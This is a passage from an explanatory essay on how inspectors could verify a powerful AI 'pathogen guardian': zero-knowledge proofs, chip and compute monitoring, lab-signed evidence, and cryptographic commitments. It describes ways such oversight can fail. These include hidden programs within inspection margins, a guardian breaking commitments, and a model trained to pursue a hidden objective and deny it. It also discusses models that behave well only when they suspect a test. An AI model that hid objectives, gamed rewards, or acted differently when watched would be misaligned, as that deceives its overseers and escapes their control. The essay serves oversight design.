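Sampling is good at catching a company that secretly answers all its customers with a cheaper model. It is less suited to checking a guardian, because changing a single word from "release" to "hold" could stop a vaccine shipment. For serious decisions, the council would need a proof that covers the whole calculation.

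The guardian could produce such proofs if it chose carefully which decisions to prove. If a proof takes 80 times as much computing as the decision itself, proving one decision in a thousand adds only 8 per cent to its computing. It could also hold a suspicious parcel at once and finish the proof within the 72 hours.

Proofs about training are much further from covering everything. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for its smallest model and 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. At the slower rate, a single prover would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens, and large models train on more than that. The council could prove that selected training steps followed the declared recipe, but a secret loyalty might come from another step.

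### Watching the computers

A proof of inference covers only the answers the council offers to prove. It can't rule out another program running elsewhere, such as one that looks for rival states' submarines.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates these two problems. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. The last column of the table applies them to the pathogen guardian.

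| Layer | How it would work | Difficulty with a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Rival states would have to trust the chips' makers |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the traffic with the declared programs | The traffic includes the guardian's secrets |
| Sensors for power use and similar signs | Inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | A small hidden program might fall within the margin of error |
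| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A guardian may need few staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may not know what the guardian is doing |
| National intelligence | Each state looks for violations with its own spies | Spies may also find the guardian's weak points |

The margin of error in inspections is a serious problem when checking a guardian. Suppose inspectors can account for 97 per cent of a data centre's computing. If the rule limits the training of huge models, the missing 3 per cent may not matter much. But in a data centre large enough to run a superintelligence, 3 per cent might be enough to search for submarines.

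Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. It will probably remain possible to evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. This was still the case in December 2026, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a LessWrong overview by a self-described non-expert who posts as David (in Somerville). A guardian would weaken the human layers by replacing staff, so it would depend more on the technical layers, which are less ready.

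The devices could also become a means of control, since a chip that reports violations might let someone switch it off remotely. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also recommend analysing the data without exposing it, which would ease the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between reassuring a rival and revealing weaknesses to it.

### When a check needs a laboratory

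Mathematics can't settle every claim about a guardian. Suppose the pathogen guardian tells the inspectors that a sequence on its secret list would make a virus deadlier. They could confirm this with a laboratory test, but only if they had the sequence.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether a cleverer procedure could avoid this. They studied claims whose truth depends on an outside source of answers, such as an experiment or a doctor's judgement. They proved that no procedure can verify all such claims in zero knowledge, even if the checker has more computing time than the original calculation took.

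Their proof resembles the following example. A table has a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes every test, but wants to keep it secret. If the checker accepts this claim without asking the laboratory about that molecule, a cheat could pick any molecule, invent a full set of passes for it, and send exactly the messages an honest prover would have sent. The checker would then accept a false claim. A reliable checker therefore has to ask about the right molecule, and can't do that without learning what it is.

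The result also covers debate, a proposed method of oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Private checks of some particular claims might still be possible. The proof uses completely random test results, so testing one molecule gives no clue about any other, and real biology has more structure than that.

Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around the problem. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, the guardian can prove in zero knowledge that it has a genuine signed result for a sequence on its list. The inspectors don't have to repeat the test or see the sequence.

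They do have to trust the laboratory, which sees the sequence and could sign a false result. The council could ask two laboratories in rival states to test the sequence independently. This would make a false result less likely, but a second group of people would know how to make the virus deadlier.

### True proofs of false pictures

A signature or proof connects a conclusion to its inputs, but someone still has to check that the inputs are true. Gopalakrishna calls this problem the "source-integrity gap". In one of his examples, an AI agent proves that a customer's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. The proof shows that the committed amount is below the limit, but not that it matches the amount in the company's records.

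Someone could tamper with a sewage sensor so that it falsely reports a dangerous virus beside a rival politician's house. The pathogen guardian could then correctly prove that its approved weights, given that reading, recommended closing the street, even though there was no virus.

Gopalakrishna prefers to solve this by creating the proof where the data comes from and having the source sign the commitment. Secure hardware can instead certify which program read the record. He built a version that joins such a certificate to the proof, but tested it only with a mock certifying authority. The council could likewise have sensors and DNA manufacturers sign their data before the guardian receives it. Someone could still pour the virus into the sewer by hand, so inspectors would sometimes need to take their own samples.

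Someone other than the guardian also has to choose the rules. An agent that set its own limit could make it so high that every order passed, and still prove that it had obeyed. In Gopalakrishna's system, only a separate governance team can approve the rules, and the software checks the team's signature each time it uses a rule. The guardian's rules should similarly carry the council's signature, and the public should be able to see when the council changes them. Even an honest council may choose bad rules. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can verify compliance with an agreed limit on the computing used to train a model, even if no one knows whether the limit makes the world safer.

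A proof also cannot constrain a system that can take the same action by another route, as Gopalakrishna notes. For example, a manufacturer might refuse to hold a parcel until the guardian provides a valid proof, but this check protects nobody if the guardian can send officers to seize the parcel without one.

### A prover clever enough to break the lock

Most of these methods assume that the prover can't solve certain mathematical problems. That is a reasonable assumption about a bank, but a superintelligence might be the first to solve them.

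Gopalakrishna's system shows what could go wrong. It commits to a number v by choosing a random number r and publishing

C = vG + rH

where G and H are fixed points on an elliptic curve, a structure in which points can be added together. Nobody is supposed to know a number x for which H = xG. Someone who found it could replace v with any other number w, use r + (v − w)/x in place of r, and get the same C. A guardian with this ability could open last year's sealed record to show whatever suited it. If the rumours about the cryptography findings of 2026 are right, AI has already found a serious weakness in curves of about this size.

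FlashProve and Sable depend on hash functions instead, which the rumours don't concern. The council could add protection by combining two unrelated hash functions, so that the guardian would have to break both. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* does this to let rival states rely on a commitment without trusting each other's standard.

The software that checks proofs can also contain mistakes, as the system behind Google's first proof did. Solberg reports that a computer has checked the mathematics behind FlashProve, but its developers have only tested the programs that carry it out. Before relying on such a system, the council should publish the checking program and reward people who get it to accept a false proof. The program contains none of the guardian's secrets, so the council has little reason to hide it.

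### How much inspectors have to see

No one can yet prove that the guardian does what the council intends, so inspectors have to investigate. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment on how much access such an investigation needs.

Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. AI companies often use a program called a reward model to score a model's answers during training. The researchers gave their model invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They trained it to exploit these flaws and to avoid admitting that it did.

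Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and the training data all identified the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

The experiment had only four teams, so it can't show exactly how much access is enough. But it suggests that inspectors who could only question a guardian might miss something that others would find in its weights and training data. The task may also have been easier than inspecting a guardian, because the teams knew there was something to look for and the training documents described the flaws the model exploited. A guardian's training data would be far larger, and another AI might have written much of it.

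Inspectors would therefore need the two things the council has most reason to keep secret. The council could let inspectors work in a secure building, where they could run any test but couldn't take the weights out. It could then publish a cryptographic commitment to the weights they had examined, and later proofs of inference would show people outside that the guardian's most serious decisions came from those same weights. If the guardian's weights changed as it learned from its work, the inspectors would have to examine it again.

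### Why inspectors may need secrets too

Tests of a guardian's behaviour are weak evidence if it behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of the model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

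This figure doesn't show that the model could tell tests from ordinary work, because it might be just as suspicious when nobody is testing it. Suppose a disloyal guardian misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it is suspicious during 96 per cent of tests but only 5 per cent of its ordinary work, inspectors see it misbehave in 4 per cent of tests, while it misbehaves in 95 per cent of its ordinary work. If it is just as suspicious during ordinary work as during tests, it misbehaves in 4 per cent of each, and the tests measure its conduct accurately.

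Inspectors therefore have to keep the guardian from recognising a test. They might hide the date, which of the outbreaks it sees are invented, and which log entries they plan to open. The warhead test relies on a similar secret, since a country that knew where each detector was going could cheat every time. Inspectors could publish how often they test and hide only when the next test will be, as with the guardian's own sampling schedule.

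Hiding even that much from a superintelligence would be difficult. The pathogen guardian reads hospital data worldwide and might notice that the patients in an invented outbreak had no earlier medical records. Inspectors could choose dates with dice and keep their plans on paper, but they would have to put the false data into systems that the guardian knows extremely well. They could also hide tests among real cases, for example by asking the guardian to reassess an old order with one detail changed.

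Secret tests carry risks. The guardian might respond to an invented outbreak by closing a real laboratory, so someone with the power to stop it has to know about the test. Inspectors could also misuse the secrecy, for example by dismissing a real failure as a test that went wrong. They could prevent suspicion of this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each test plan beforehand and revealing the plan afterward.
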